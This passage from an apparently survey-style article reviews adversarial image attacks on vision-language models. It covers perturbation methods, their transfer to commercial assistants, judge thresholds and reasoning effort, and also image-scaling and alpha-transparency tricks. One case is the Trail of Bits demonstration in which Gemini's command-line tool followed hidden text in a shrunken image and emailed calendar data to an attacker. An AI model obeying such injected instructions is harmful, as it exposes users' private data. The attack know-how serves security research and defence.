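OpenFlamingo can also take captioned example pictures before the final picture. With four examples, the success rate for the password message at 1/255 was 53.2% if the attacker perturbed only the final picture and 86.0% if the attacker perturbed all five.

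Forcing a model to produce exact wording takes far more computation than making its caption wrong. In a separate test on 100 pictures with a perturbation limit of 1/255, Schlarmann and Hein varied the number of attack steps. They measured the damage from the untargeted attack with CIDEr, which compares a caption's phrases with those in human-written captions and gives rare phrases more weight.

| Steps | Untargeted: caption score | Targeted: exact caption produced |
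|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.6 | 0% |
| 100 | 19.4 | 12% |
| 500 | 15.7 | 56% |
| 5,000 | 7.5 | 83% |

CIDEr has no fixed maximum. OpenFlamingo scored 84.0 on clean pictures in the main experiment, and human captions assigned to the wrong pictures scored about 3. In that experiment, an untargeted attack of 500 steps lowered the model's score to 9.6 with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and to 1.7 with a budget of 4/255. At the larger budget, the model's captions scored lower than the mismatched human captions, and some only repeated a phrase such as "spider web".

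Newer open models proved just as easy to control as OpenFlamingo. In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL with a method they call VMA. Plain PGD failed to make LLaVA produce exact sentences. VMA uses an optimiser with momentum and, like Carlini and Wagner's attack, a smooth function instead of a projection.

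The tests combined five prompts, ten pictures and ten target sentences. Success rates ranged from 78% to 100%, depending on the model and the prompt, and averaged about 90%. The paper's experiments use perturbation budgets of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255. Since the target sentences were unrelated to the pictures, the results show close control over the output, but only for an attacker who has all the model's weights.

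### Attacking the encoder alone

An attacker who only wants the answers to be wrong can leave the language model out of the calculation. VEAttack, by Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, needs only the encoder's weights. It runs PGD to minimise the cosine similarity between the encoder's tokens before and after the perturbation:

minimise cos(f(x + δ), f(x))

Here f(x) stands for the tokens of all the tiles. The attack is untargeted, and the attacker doesn't need to know the question or the right answer.

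Earlier encoder attacks, including AttackVLM, changed the embedding of the class token, which summarises the picture but which LLaVA doesn't use. On LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion weights, a perturbation budget of 2/255 lowered the caption score from 115.5 to 43.6 when the attack changed only the class token, and to 10.8 when it changed only the tile tokens. Attacking both lowered it to 22.0, so including the class token made the attack weaker.

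Mei and colleagues also prove that a linear projector can't erase a change in the tokens. If the tokens change by Δ, the projected vectors change by at least σ · Δ, where σ is the smallest factor by which the projector stretches any direction. With σ = 0.5, a change of 4 in the tokens gives a change of at least 2 in the vectors that the language model reads. The proof assumes that σ is above zero and that the projector is linear, but LLaVA-1.5's projector is slightly nonlinear. The proof also doesn't establish whether the model's answer changes, so the evidence that the attack works comes from the experiments.

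In those experiments, attacking the encoder alone worked almost as well as attacking the whole model. At 4/255, VEAttack, which targets only the encoder, lowered the caption score of the same LLaVA model to 7.1. A stronger form of Schlarmann and Hein's attack, with gradients through the whole model, lowered the score to 3.1 but would have taken an estimated 41.9 hours for the full dataset, compared with 8.5 for VEAttack. An attack through the whole model also has to be run again for each task, because perturbations computed for captions did much less harm to answers, and vice versa.

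### Captions, answers and counts

VEAttack's perturbations don't depend on the task, so they allow a comparison of how different tasks suffer. These are the scores for LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion weights:

| Test | Task | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Loss at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Write a caption | 115.5 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 94% |
| TextVQA | Answer questions about text in the picture | 37.1 | 13.8 | 10.1 | 73% |
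| POPE | Say whether an object is present | 84.5 | 47.5 | 42.8 | 49% |
| VQAv2 | Answer general questions | 74.5 | 42.9 | 38.4 | 48% |

Mei and colleagues suggest that the model relies less on the picture when it answers a question than when it writes a caption. Its average attention to image tokens was 0.10 for captions and 0.08 for questions, while its average attention to the user's instructions was 0.35 for captions and 0.47 for questions.

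The difference in attention to the image is small, and guessing may explain more. A caption for the wrong picture scores close to zero, but many VQAv2 questions need only a yes or a no, so a model can still get a good share right without any information from the picture. Text in a picture is hard to guess, and TextVQA scores fall much further than VQAv2 scores. POPE also uses yes-or-no questions, but its F1 score counts only correct "yes" answers as successes. Random guessing scores 50 on a balanced set, so LLaVA's 42.8 may mean that it often answered "no" about objects that were in the picture.

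Visual question answering is no safer than captioning when the attack targets the answer. Schlarmann and Hein's attack raised the loss on the correct answer. With a perturbation of 1/255, it reduced OpenFlamingo's accuracy from 34.7% to 1.9% on OK-VQA, a benchmark of questions that need outside knowledge. Such an attack also suppresses answers the model could have guessed.

Few studies appear to directly measure how perturbed images affect counting. VQAv2 includes counting questions, but its overall accuracy combines them with the rest. The effect probably depends on the attack. If a perturbation makes the model mistake three dogs for cats, the model may still count three animals. An attack like VEAttack, which disturbs all the tokens, could also remove the information the model needs to tell the animals apart and count them. Some answers would still be right by luck, since small numbers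 are easy to guess.

### Changing one object

V-Attack, which appeared at the CVPR conference in 2026, aims to change a single object in a model's otherwise accurate description of an image. Such an error is harder to notice than a description that is wrong throughout, which may make a user suspicious.

The difficulty is that, after many layers of self-attention, a token from a tile on the dog also carries information about the rest of the scene. Nie and colleagues therefore work with the value vectors in the last attention layer, from before that layer's mixing. In a picture with a dog and a horse, the best match to "dog" among the value vectors had a similarity of 0.28, compared with 0.22 among the final tokens. For "horse", the figures were 0.33 and 0.25. The attack repeats these steps:

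1. Compute the value vectors of all the tiles in one or more surrogate encoders, and refine them with an extra round of self-attention.
2. Compare each vector with the text embedding of "dog".
3. Select the vectors whose similarity is above the midpoint between the highest and the lowest. If the similarities run from 0.04 to 0.28, the cut-off is 0.16.
4. Change the pixels to raise the sum of cos(vᵢ, "cat") − cos(vᵢ, "dog") over the selected vectors.

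Selecting the vectors matters a great deal. Without it, the attack's score on questions put to DeepSeek-VL fell from 0.636 to 0.463.

The table gives the caption scores on 300 COCO pictures at 16/255. The single surrogate is the encoder that LLaVA uses. The ensemble consists of three other CLIP encoders.

| Model | V-Attack, single surrogate | V-Attack, ensemble | M-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.554 | 0.504 | 0.370 |
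| InternVL | 0.283 | 0.536 | 0.405 |
| DeepSeek-VL | 0.210 | 0.560 | 0.483 |

The attack success rates in *V-Attack* are average scores, not the share of attempts that succeeded. Under the rules in the paper's supplement, an answer scores 1 if it names only the new object, 0 if it names only the original, and 0.5 otherwise, even if it names neither. A score of 0.56 could therefore mean complete success on anywhere from 12% to 56% of pictures. The headline improvement of 36% over earlier attacks holds only for questions, while the paper's averages for captions give 26%.

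A smaller perturbation budget weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the ensemble version scored 0.471 on LLaVA with a budget of 16/255 and 0.352 with a budget of 8/255.

Nie and colleagues show mainly through examples that the rest of the description survives. In one, the model describes an apple next to a black office telephone on a desk, and only the apple is false. Cao and colleagues measure this by asking the model about unrelated parts of the scene. Their attack pulls some of the Q-Former's outputs towards the target and holds the others near their original values. In their example, the model gives the wrong colour for a pedestrian's coat but still describes the road correctly. They report that the attack is better than earlier ones at both changing the target and preserving the rest.

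### A wrong picture or changed conduct

All the encoder attacks above make the model misperceive the image while it still follows its usual rules and instructions. Other images are meant to change the model's conduct, for example by making it ignore its safety rules or follow instructions that its user never gave. An attack through the whole model can cause either a false caption or a change in conduct.

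Zhang and colleagues separate the two by imagining an attacker who can replace what the model sees with any picture, while the model stays honest. No misperception attack can achieve more than this attacker can. The attacker can make the model misidentify someone by showing it a picture of another person. But no picture would make an honest model with access to the news answer "Who died today?" with the name of someone who is alive.

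Misperception also transfers between models more reliably than jailbreaks do. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that images meant to override safety rules rarely worked on models other than those they were made for. They transferred partially between models that started from identical weights, but not between models whose projectors had gone through different training stages. Zhang and colleagues attribute the success of misperception to basic visual features that different encoders share.

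*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer et al., 2025) offers a geometric explanation for the failures. Two networks can give the same output for every input but store their features along differently rotated axes. A change to the input then affects both equally, but a change to the first network's internal vectors, copied into the second, points in an effectively random direction. For vectors of H numbers, the typical effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first. When H is 4,096, that is about 1.2%, and it is as likely to help the attack as to hinder it.

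Researchers argue that images act on a language model much like changes to its internal vectors, because each model's projector arranges visual information in its own way. None of the model pairs they compared had similar image vectors just after the projector. Attacks on internal vectors did transfer between language models fine-tuned from the same base model, and those models' vectors were closely aligned.

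By itself, this explanation seems to rule out the transfer of misperception too, since those images pass through the same projectors. The way developers train projectors probably explains the difference. If a perturbation makes an encoder's output resemble that of a cat photograph, any projector trained on pictures of cats can convert it into its own language model's representation of a cat. An image meant to change the model's behavior may depend on an output that resembles no ordinary picture, which another projector could convert into anything. Gupta and colleagues didn't test misperception images on vision-language models, so this remains an inference.

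Even misperception transfers only if the encoders respond similarly to the perturbation. Mei and colleagues computed perturbations on one ordinary CLIP encoder at 16/255 and tested them on models with other encoders. MiniGPT-4's caption score fell from 96.7 to 55.2, but Qwen-VL's fell only from 138.5 to 131.2. V-Attack was similarly limited with a single surrogate, but using several helped. On InternVL and DeepSeek-VL, attacks computed on an ensemble of surrogates scored about two to three times as high as those computed on LLaVA's encoder alone.

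## What commercial assistants say about perturbed images

The companies behind GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok keep their image encoders secret, so attacks on these assistants rely on transfer from public encoders. In 2023, such an attack fooled Google's assistant about one time in five. These attacks now succeed almost every time against some current assistants, although OpenAI's newest models are harder to fool.

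### From Bard to GPT-4.5

Google's Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, was an early target. *How Good is Google Bard's Visual Understanding?* (2023) tested it on a handful of adversarial pictures, and it answered wrongly on all of them. Later that year, Yinpeng Dong and colleagues ran a larger test with the SSA-CWA attack in *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* According to Li and colleagues, the attack succeeded on 22% of pictures, and Bard rejected another 5%. Dong and colleagues reported a 45% success rate against GPT-4V, the first version of GPT-4 that could read pictures. They counted any wrong description as a success, so both success rates are for untargeted attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) notes that Bard's strong text filters did not protect it.

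Attack success rates rose sharply in 2025 with M-Attack, from Li and colleagues. They paired 100 photographs with 100 unrelated target pictures and perturbed each photograph to make assistants describe the target instead. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the attack succeeded in 95% of cases on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% on o1 and 78% on Gemini 2.0. The best earlier attack in their comparison had reached 42% on GPT-4o. Anthropic's models were much harder to fool, at 29% for Claude 3.5 and 37% for Claude 3.7. Reducing the budget to 8/255 lowered the success rate to 82% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5.

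### Why matching crops works better than matching whole pictures

AttackVLM, the earlier method, moves the embedding of the whole perturbed image closer to that of the whole target. At each step, M-Attack instead takes a random crop covering between half and all of the perturbed image, enlarges it to full size, and moves its embedding closer to that of a crop of the target.

When the attack matches whole pictures, the search can find a pattern that works only as a unit, at one size and in one position on one encoder's tile grid. Cropping keeps changing the size and position, so such a pattern no longer works, and each part of the picture has to contain some of the target's content. Li and colleagues found that whole-picture matching gave the highest similarity to the target but the lowest success on the assistants, which is the same overfitting seen in other transfer attacks. The result depends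 on cropping the perturbed picture and changes little if the target is cropped too.

The crops also affect where the perturbation ends up. A square crop with half the picture's area has sides 71% as long as the picture's, so wherever it falls, it includes the middle 41% of the width and height. Few crops include any given corner, so the changes build up in the middle, where the subject usually is.

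M-Attack also averages over an ensemble of three CLIP encoders, which split the image into tiles 14, 16 and 32 pixels wide. The small tiles contribute fine detail and the large ones overall shape. Without the ensemble, the attack's success rate fell by about 40%.

M-Attack-V2 fixes two weaknesses in M-Attack. First, the gradient of vision transformers is unstable, so Zhao and colleagues average it over ten crops per step. Second, M-Attack crops the target image as heavily as the source, so a crop that catches only background gives the search a different goal for that step. M-Attack-V2 keeps at least 90% of the target and adds two similar pictures from COCO as extra goals. Without the fixes for both weaknesses, success fell from 58% to 32% on GPT-6 Luna and from 68% to 49% on GPT-6 Astra.

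Both versions match only the encoders' final output. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) argues that this causes overfitting to the surrogate, so stronger attacks may be possible.

### Results on the models of October 2026

In the October 2026 version of their paper, Zhao and colleagues test six current assistants. The table gives M-Attack-V2's success rate in three of their experiments: the main test on 100 image pairs, a test of different budgets, also on 100 pairs, and a repeat on 1,000 pairs.

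| Assistant | Main test, 16/255 | Budget test, 16/255 | Budget test, 8/255 | Budget test, 4/255 | 1,000 pairs, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 60% | 68% | 44% | 13% | 53% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61% | 64% | 51% | 20% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 76% | 58% | 49% | 19% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 94% | 69% | 20% | 88% |
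| Grok 4.7 | 98% | 100% | 98% | 57% | 97% |

Grok is the easiest to fool. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, where changes are hard to see, it described the attacker's scene more than half the time. Gemini looks just as easy to fool at 16/255 but becomes much harder to fool as the budget shrinks. The three OpenAI models are the hardest to fool at 8/255 and above, though they still fail about half the time at 8/255.

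Astra's figure is 60% in the main test and 68% in the budget test, apparently with the same settings. With only 100 pairs, chance can explain that gap. The 53% from 1,000 pairs is the better estimate, with a margin of error of about three points. All five assistants in the larger test scored lower than in the main test, so the original 100 pairs were probably a little easier than average. The paper's abstract uses the figures from the 100 pairs.

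Higher success rates than these are possible. When Zhao and colleagues added two public models to their surrogates, the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B and the image encoder DINOv2, success on the 100 pairs rose to 73% for Astra, 75% for Sol and 83% for Luna.

### What the judge accepts

In these tests, the assistant under attack describes both the perturbed picture and the real target picture, and a language model acting as judge scores how similar the two descriptions are. Li and colleagues counted any score above 0.3 as a success. Zhao and colleagues kept that threshold and used GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge, so it also scored its own descriptions.

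The threshold matters enormously. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reran M-Attack on GPT-4o with much stricter ones:

| Threshold | M-Attack's success on GPT-4o | Test by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% | Li and colleagues |
| 0.8 | 22.4% | *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs* |
| 0.9 | 6.4% | *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs* |

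The threshold probably accounts for most of the gap between the two studies, though they may differ in other ways too. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) shows the same threshold effect on GPT-5.4. Its own attack produced descriptions with an average similarity of 0.41, which is above 0.3, but only 3.8% of them reached 0.9.

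A threshold of 0.3 rarely passes unrelated descriptions. AttackVLM, which hardly transfers at all, scored between 0% and 5% on the six current assistants with the same judge. The loosest keyword test, which requires a quarter of the target's keywords, is less reliable. It gave AttackVLM 11% to 18%, presumably because words like "person" match by chance. A threshold of 0.9 may be too strict, because two accurate descriptions of the same picture can differ in wording and emphasis. The right threshold depends on what the attacker wants. A loose match is enough if the assistant only has to overlook the real scene, but an attacker who wants it to name a particular product needs a closer match.

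### Are newer models safer?

Zhao and colleagues also report M-Attack-V2's results on older assistants, all at 16/255. The last column is the share of answers that matched at least half of the target's keywords.

| Assistant | Judge | Success | Half the keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 99% | 78% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | GPT-4o | 100% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | GPT-6.1 Sol | 60% | 50% |
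| Claude 3.7, extended thinking | GPT-4o | 67% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low reasoning effort | GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | 97% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-6.1 Sol | 95% | 79% |

OpenAI's models have become harder to fool with this attack, Anthropic's have become much easier, and Google's have hardly changed.

The change of judge makes the comparison less certain. Humans wrote the keywords, but a language model decided whether each answer matched them, and that model changed from GPT-4o to GPT-6.1 Sol. A stricter judge can't explain the whole pattern, though, because it should have lowered Claude's score along with OpenAI's, and Claude's rose by 30 points.

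In a single comparison, *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs* also found that OpenAI's models had become harder to fool. At a threshold of 0.8, M-Attack succeeded on 22.4% of pictures for GPT-4o but only 2.1% for GPT-5.4. The rate fell from 7.7% for Gemini 2.5 to 5.7% for Gemini 3.1, but rose from 9.3% for Claude 4.6 to 13.2% for Claude 4.7. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 was still about as easy to fool as GPT-4o, so something in OpenAI's image processing probably changed between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4.

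These tests can't show what changed. A deliberate defence would lower the success rate, but so would a new encoder that resembles CLIP less. In the second case, the model would be no harder to attack for someone with a better surrogate.

Results on the models just before GPT-6 suggest that some of the resistance works only against older attacks. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested a new attack on three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 1,000 pairs for each. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the better of the two strongest earlier attacks succeeded in 25.0% of cases. The new attack succeeded in 55.7%, and averaged 66.7% across all five models. Its advantage over the earlier attacks was about 30 percentage points on each of the OpenAI models but only 7 to 10 points on the other two.

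The same test is a reason for caution about which attack is best. Of the two earlier attacks, MPCAttack did better on average, at 45.2%, than M-Attack-V2. In Zhao and colleagues' own tests, M-Attack-V2 clearly beats MPCAttack on every GPT-6 model. The two studies used different assistants, but in both, the researchers' own attack performed best.

### False verdicts on events and people

In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich asked what a successful attack could make people believe. They ran a plain PGD attack for 15,000 steps, mostly with a budget of 8/255.

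In one experiment, the researchers used eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks, the selection of prisoners at Auschwitz and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. They perturbed each photograph towards the text "fake news" and asked six models, five times per picture, whether it was authentic. In another, they showed four models the 90 altered portraits of public figures described earlier and asked who each person was.

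| Model | Historical event called fake | Intended person named | True person missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | not tested | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | declines to name people | declines to name people |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
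| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | declines to name people | declines to name people |

The results on historical photographs are alarming but hard to interpret. Each figure rests on only 40 answers about eight pictures. (Zhang and colleagues write that every model except Claude was fooled in the majority of cases, but Qwen's rate was 47.5%.) More importantly, the pictures really had been altered. When ChatGPT answers that the moon landing photograph looks altered or synthetic, the perturbation may have conveyed the idea of fake news, or ChatGPT may have detected the noise and drawn the wrong conclusion about the event. Either way, a user could conclude from the answer that the landing was staged. The study gives no rate for the unaltered photographs or for photographs perturbed towards something neutral, either of which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

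The identity test is easier to interpret, because noise alone doesn't make a model name one particular celebrity. Models named the intended person more often when both people were of the same gender, and least often, 23% of the time, when a man's photograph was meant to pass for a woman's. Rates also differed by race, but the researchers call these results preliminary because each group had at most three people. Success depended heavily on the perturbation budget, and at 4/255 the models almost never named the intended person.

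A small perturbation can be enough when the attacker only needs to make the better product look worse, which is easier than producing a precise false description. Zhang and colleagues showed six models pictures of an Apple Watch and a cheaper Samsung watch, and all six recommended the Apple Watch. When they perturbed the Apple Watch picture towards a toy watch made of candy, at only 4/255, most of the models switched to the Samsung. The study also found that perturbed pictures often get past content filters.

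### Confident accounts of the wrong scene

When an attack works, the assistant's answer usually reads like any other, with a fluent description of the attacker's scene and reasons for its verdict. Zhang and colleagues perturbed a picture of Roaccutane, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects, to make models mistake it for a vitamin supplement for pregnant women. In all five attempts, five of the six models said the product was safe to take during pregnancy. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning.

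A long answer can reveal the attack. In the reverse experiment, Zhang and colleagues showed Grok an image of a box of the painkiller Tylenol, perturbed towards Roaccutane. Grok warned of severe harm to the baby and then explained at length why Roaccutane is dangerous. A user holding a box of Tylenol might well notice that Grok was describing a different drug. When asked for a single sentence, Grok gave the same wrong verdict without the explanation.

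Failed attacks often affect the assistant's answer too. Li and colleagues counted vague answers, with words such as "blurry" or "abstract", among pictures that had not produced the target description. The share ranged from 6% to 29% for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, depending on the attack, and from 45% to 76% for Gemini 2.0. In these cases the perturbation disrupted the model's description without replacing it with another coherent one. Zhao and colleagues noticed that successful attacks tend to have a target image with one clear subject in the centre.

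Some assistants refuse to name people, which blocks an identity attack as long as they keep refusing. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both declined when Zhang and colleagues showed them a news article about a drug arrest, perturbed towards a picture of Elon Musk. With an article about the death of the South Korean actor Ahn Sung-ki, both models named Musk every time. The researchers suspect that the refusals had to do with the first article's criminal subject. If so, refusal depends on context and is a poor safeguard against misidentification.

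Pictures with prominent text are harder to attack, probably because current assistants read text so well. When Zhang and colleagues perturbed only the photograph in a screenshot of an article, the attack failed on every model. It worked when they perturbed the whole screenshot, but failed again if the question referred to the text, for example by asking what the article said about the person. Attacking the medicine boxes required a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one, and even then the answers often repeated words from the real label.

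Pictures with little detail seem to be easier to attack. Zhao and colleagues ran M-Attack-V2 on chest X-rays and overhead photographs, using the same everyday scenes as targets. Against Claude 3.7, the attack's success rate was 67% on ordinary photographs, 73% on overhead photographs and 83% on X-rays. An X-ray has few recognisable objects of its own to compete with the ones the attacker adds.

Assistants can sometimes detect that an image has been altered and still misread what it shows. Zhang and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 a picture of a woman next to a copy perturbed to make models see a man. Claude described two people of different genders, as did Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT. When asked which picture someone had manipulated, all three chose the right one because of its visible noise, but they still didn't recognize it as a copy of the other.

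OpenAI's o3 model behaved similarly in Zhao and colleagues' tests. It can zoom in on part of a picture while it reasons, and in some cases it called an area glitchy or uncertain and inspected it more closely, but its final description still followed the attacker's target. The attack's overall success rate against o3 was 98%.

### What more reasoning changes

Many current assistants can spend more or less time reasoning before they answer. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 at three levels of effort, at 16/255:

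| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2, success | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| M-Attack-V2, half the keywords | 79% | 73% | 71% |
| M-Attack, success | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| M-Attack, half the keywords | 65% | 61% | 60% |

Higher effort may help slightly, since the numbers fall steadily in three of the four rows. But the largest fall is eight points on 100 pictures, which could be chance, and GPT-5 at high effort still described the wrong scene almost every time.

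These attacks succeeded about as often on models with a reasoning mode as on those without one. M-Attack succeeded on 37% of pictures for Claude 3.7 and 35% for its thinking version, and on 78% for Gemini 2.0 and 81% for its thinking version. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment* reported similarly small differences in 2026, using its own attack and a threshold of 0.9. With thinking, the success rate went from 3.8% to 3.3% on GPT-5.4, from 12.1% to 15.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 4.0% to 4.6% on Gemini 3 Flash. Zhao and colleagues ran the GPT-6 models only at low effort.

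Li and colleagues' explanation is that the reasoning takes place only in text and the two versions of a model probably share the same encoder, so both start from the same misperception. Zooming in makes the model process part of the image again, but a perturbation computed on random crops still works on a crop.

This seems to conflict with a well-known result from OpenAI. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) had o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer under a variety of attacks. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero, without any adversarial training for those tasks. They also report important exceptions, and transferred image perturbations appear to be another. A model can read a misleading instruction and check it against its rules, but it can reason about a perturbed image only through the encoder's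 distorted version, so it has no accurate version to check against.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu and Xiang, 2025) found that longer reasoning also makes small open models more robust, but only while the attacker can't see the intermediate steps. If the attacker can see them, longer reasoning consistently makes the models less robust.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) comes closest to explaining the image results, because it includes white-box attacks on images. It proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the model's training data. On this account, a model with adversarial training can benefit from extra reasoning because perturbed images are familiar to it, while a less robust model benefits only when the perturbation is small. An assistant whose encoder misidentifies the image would need a better encoder before longer reasoning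 could help much.

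## Manipulations that do not add pixel noise

The attacks described so far mostly add a faint, calculated pattern to the whole image. An attacker can also rotate or relight an image, change a few pixels by a large amount, or hide content that appears only after software prepares the file for the model.

Some of these manipulations exploit the network, and others exploit the image processing that comes before it. One way to tell them apart is to show a person the image exactly as it reached the network. If the person sees what the model reported, the network's output was correct for its input and the fault lies in the processing. If the person still sees the original scene, the fault lies in the network.

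### Content that appears when a picture shrinks

Many systems shrink large pictures before passing them to the model. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour reduction, keeps some pixels and drops the rest. Shrinking a 2,240 × 2,240 picture tenfold in each direction, for example, keeps 50,176 of its about 5 million pixels, or 1%. An attacker who controls those pixels controls the model's entire input, even though a person viewing the full-size picture sees mostly the other 99%.

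Qixue Xiao and colleagues turned this into an attack in *Seeing Is Not Believing* (2019). Erwin Quiring and colleagues traced the cause in *Adversarial Preprocessing* (2020): many resizing methods read a fixed number of pixels for each output pixel, however strong the reduction. For a reduction by ten in each direction, the numbers are:

| Method | Pixels read per output pixel | Share of the picture that counts |
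|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 1 | 1% |
| Bilinear, without smoothing | 4 | 4% |
| Bicubic, without smoothing | 16, with unequal weights | 16% |
| Averaging over the whole block | 100 | 100% |

Suppose an attacker changes one pixel in a block of 100 from black to white. If the software keeps only that pixel, the output changes by 255 brightness levels. If it averages the block, the output changes by about 2.5. To shift the average by 100 levels, the attacker would have to turn about 40 pixels white, which a person would also see in the full-size image.

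A pixel budget describes this attack poorly because the change is tiny in L0 but can reach the maximum possible in L∞. A person who zooms in may notice a regular grid of odd dots. Xia and Chen (2025) note in *AlphaDog* that the hidden picture can also become visible if the image is not shrunk enough. The attacker has to know the target size and the resizing method, and cropping or filtering the picture before resizing can spoil the effect.

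*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes pictures that look harmless at full size but show written instructions once the system has shrunk them. The attack worked on deployed products, including Google's Gemini command-line tool, Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's assistant. In the most serious case, the command-line tool followed the hidden text and sent the user's calendar data to the attacker's email address.

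That theft also depended on a setting that let the assistant use a connected service without asking the user. Trail of Bits had to work out each system's resizing method before it could attack. It gives no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but not how reliable it is.

Averaging defeats the scattered-dot version of the attack, but Trail of Bits advises against relying on a safer resizing method, because such attacks aren't limited to the three common resizing methods. Any method that shrinks a picture, including averaging, removes fine detail, so a faint, broad shape that the detail masked at full size can become easier to see. The company recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing users the picture the model receives. Vertex AI Studio instead displayed the full-size original.

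The abstract of *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk on the same work, lists dithering as well as resizing as a step that attackers can exploit in this way. Dithering imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

### Transparency that the model ignores

Some image formats, such as PNG, store a fourth number for each pixel, called alpha, which sets how opaque the pixel is. A viewer blends the pixel with the background behind it:

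displayed value = α · c + (1 − α) · b

Here c is the stored value, b is the background, and α runs from 0 (transparent) to 1 (opaque). Many image pipelines discard α and pass c to the model. Take a dark grey pixel with a stored value of 40 and an α of 0.2:

| Where the pixel goes | Background | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | White, 255 | 212, light grey |
| Preview on a Mac | Grey, 150 | 128, middle grey |
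| Photos on Windows 10 | Dark grey, 64 | 59, dark grey |
| Pipeline that discards alpha | None | 40, dark grey |

A person viewing the image in a browser sees light grey where the model receives dark grey. Across a whole picture, the person can see one scene while the model receives an unrelated one. The attack works only in grey areas because the transparency value α applies equally to red, green and blue, so it can lighten or darken a pixel but can't turn red into blue.

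Xia and Chen tested 100 vision systems, 80 with public code and 20 commercial. Of these, 98 discarded the alpha (transparency) channel, including ChatGPT with GPT-4, Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure's service. The other two blended the image with a background, which was black for Google's Bard and white for Google's Cloud Vision. In one example, people saw a speed limit of 20 where ChatGPT read 75. Xia and Chen also fooled the two systems that blend, using images that look different against the system's background than against the viewer's.

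They report success on every picture and every system that could open the file. This result isn't comparable with the success rates of noise attacks, because the network receives an ordinary picture of a 75 sign and reads it correctly.

All twenty participants who looked at the pictures saw only the intended scene and noticed nothing odd. The evidence is weaker for image viewers with a grey background, where Xia and Chen rely on a mean squared error below 0.08 between the intended and the displayed picture, on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of 0.08 corresponds to a typical difference of about 72 steps out of 255. Anyone could see that difference next to the original, though a picture that is only darker might not arouse suspicion.

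Earlier work fits this account. *Transparency Attacks* (2024) reported the weakness in YOLOv5 and in GPT-4's vision model. Its follow-up, *Exploiting Alpha Transparency In Language And Vision-Based AI Systems* (2024), noted that Bard had seemed immune but demonstrated a working attack on its successor, Gemini. This difference would be expected if Bard blended transparent pixels and Gemini discarded the alpha channel, as Xia and Chen found Gemini's API does.

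The same mismatch exists in video. Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, combined ten pairs of driving videos so that a person would see one video and a detector would respond to the other, hidden one. They tested YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLO11, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN. In all ten cases, each detector's boxes matched the hidden video better than the visible one. The average overlap score was 44% for the hidden video and 8% for the visible one. Gemini 2.0 Flash also described the hidden scene in the three examples shown.

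Their claim of 100% success in all experiments is too strong. On 6,660 videos of human actions, a video version of CLIP ranked the hidden action first in 71.6% of cases and among its top five in 90.7%. It ranked the visible action first in only 0.06%, so the attack still almost always hid that action from the model.

Pixel budgets don't measure these attacks, because the stored colours differ completely from the displayed ones even though the displayed picture may match the intended one exactly.

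Xia and Chen reported the problem to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which replied that they were working on it. In October 2024, their university said the researchers were working with the companies on a fix (UTSA, 2024). Neither account describes a finished fix, and Trail of Bits doesn't mention one for resizing. All these tests date from 2025 or earlier, so it is unclear which assistants are still vulnerable.

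### The same picture for the person and the model

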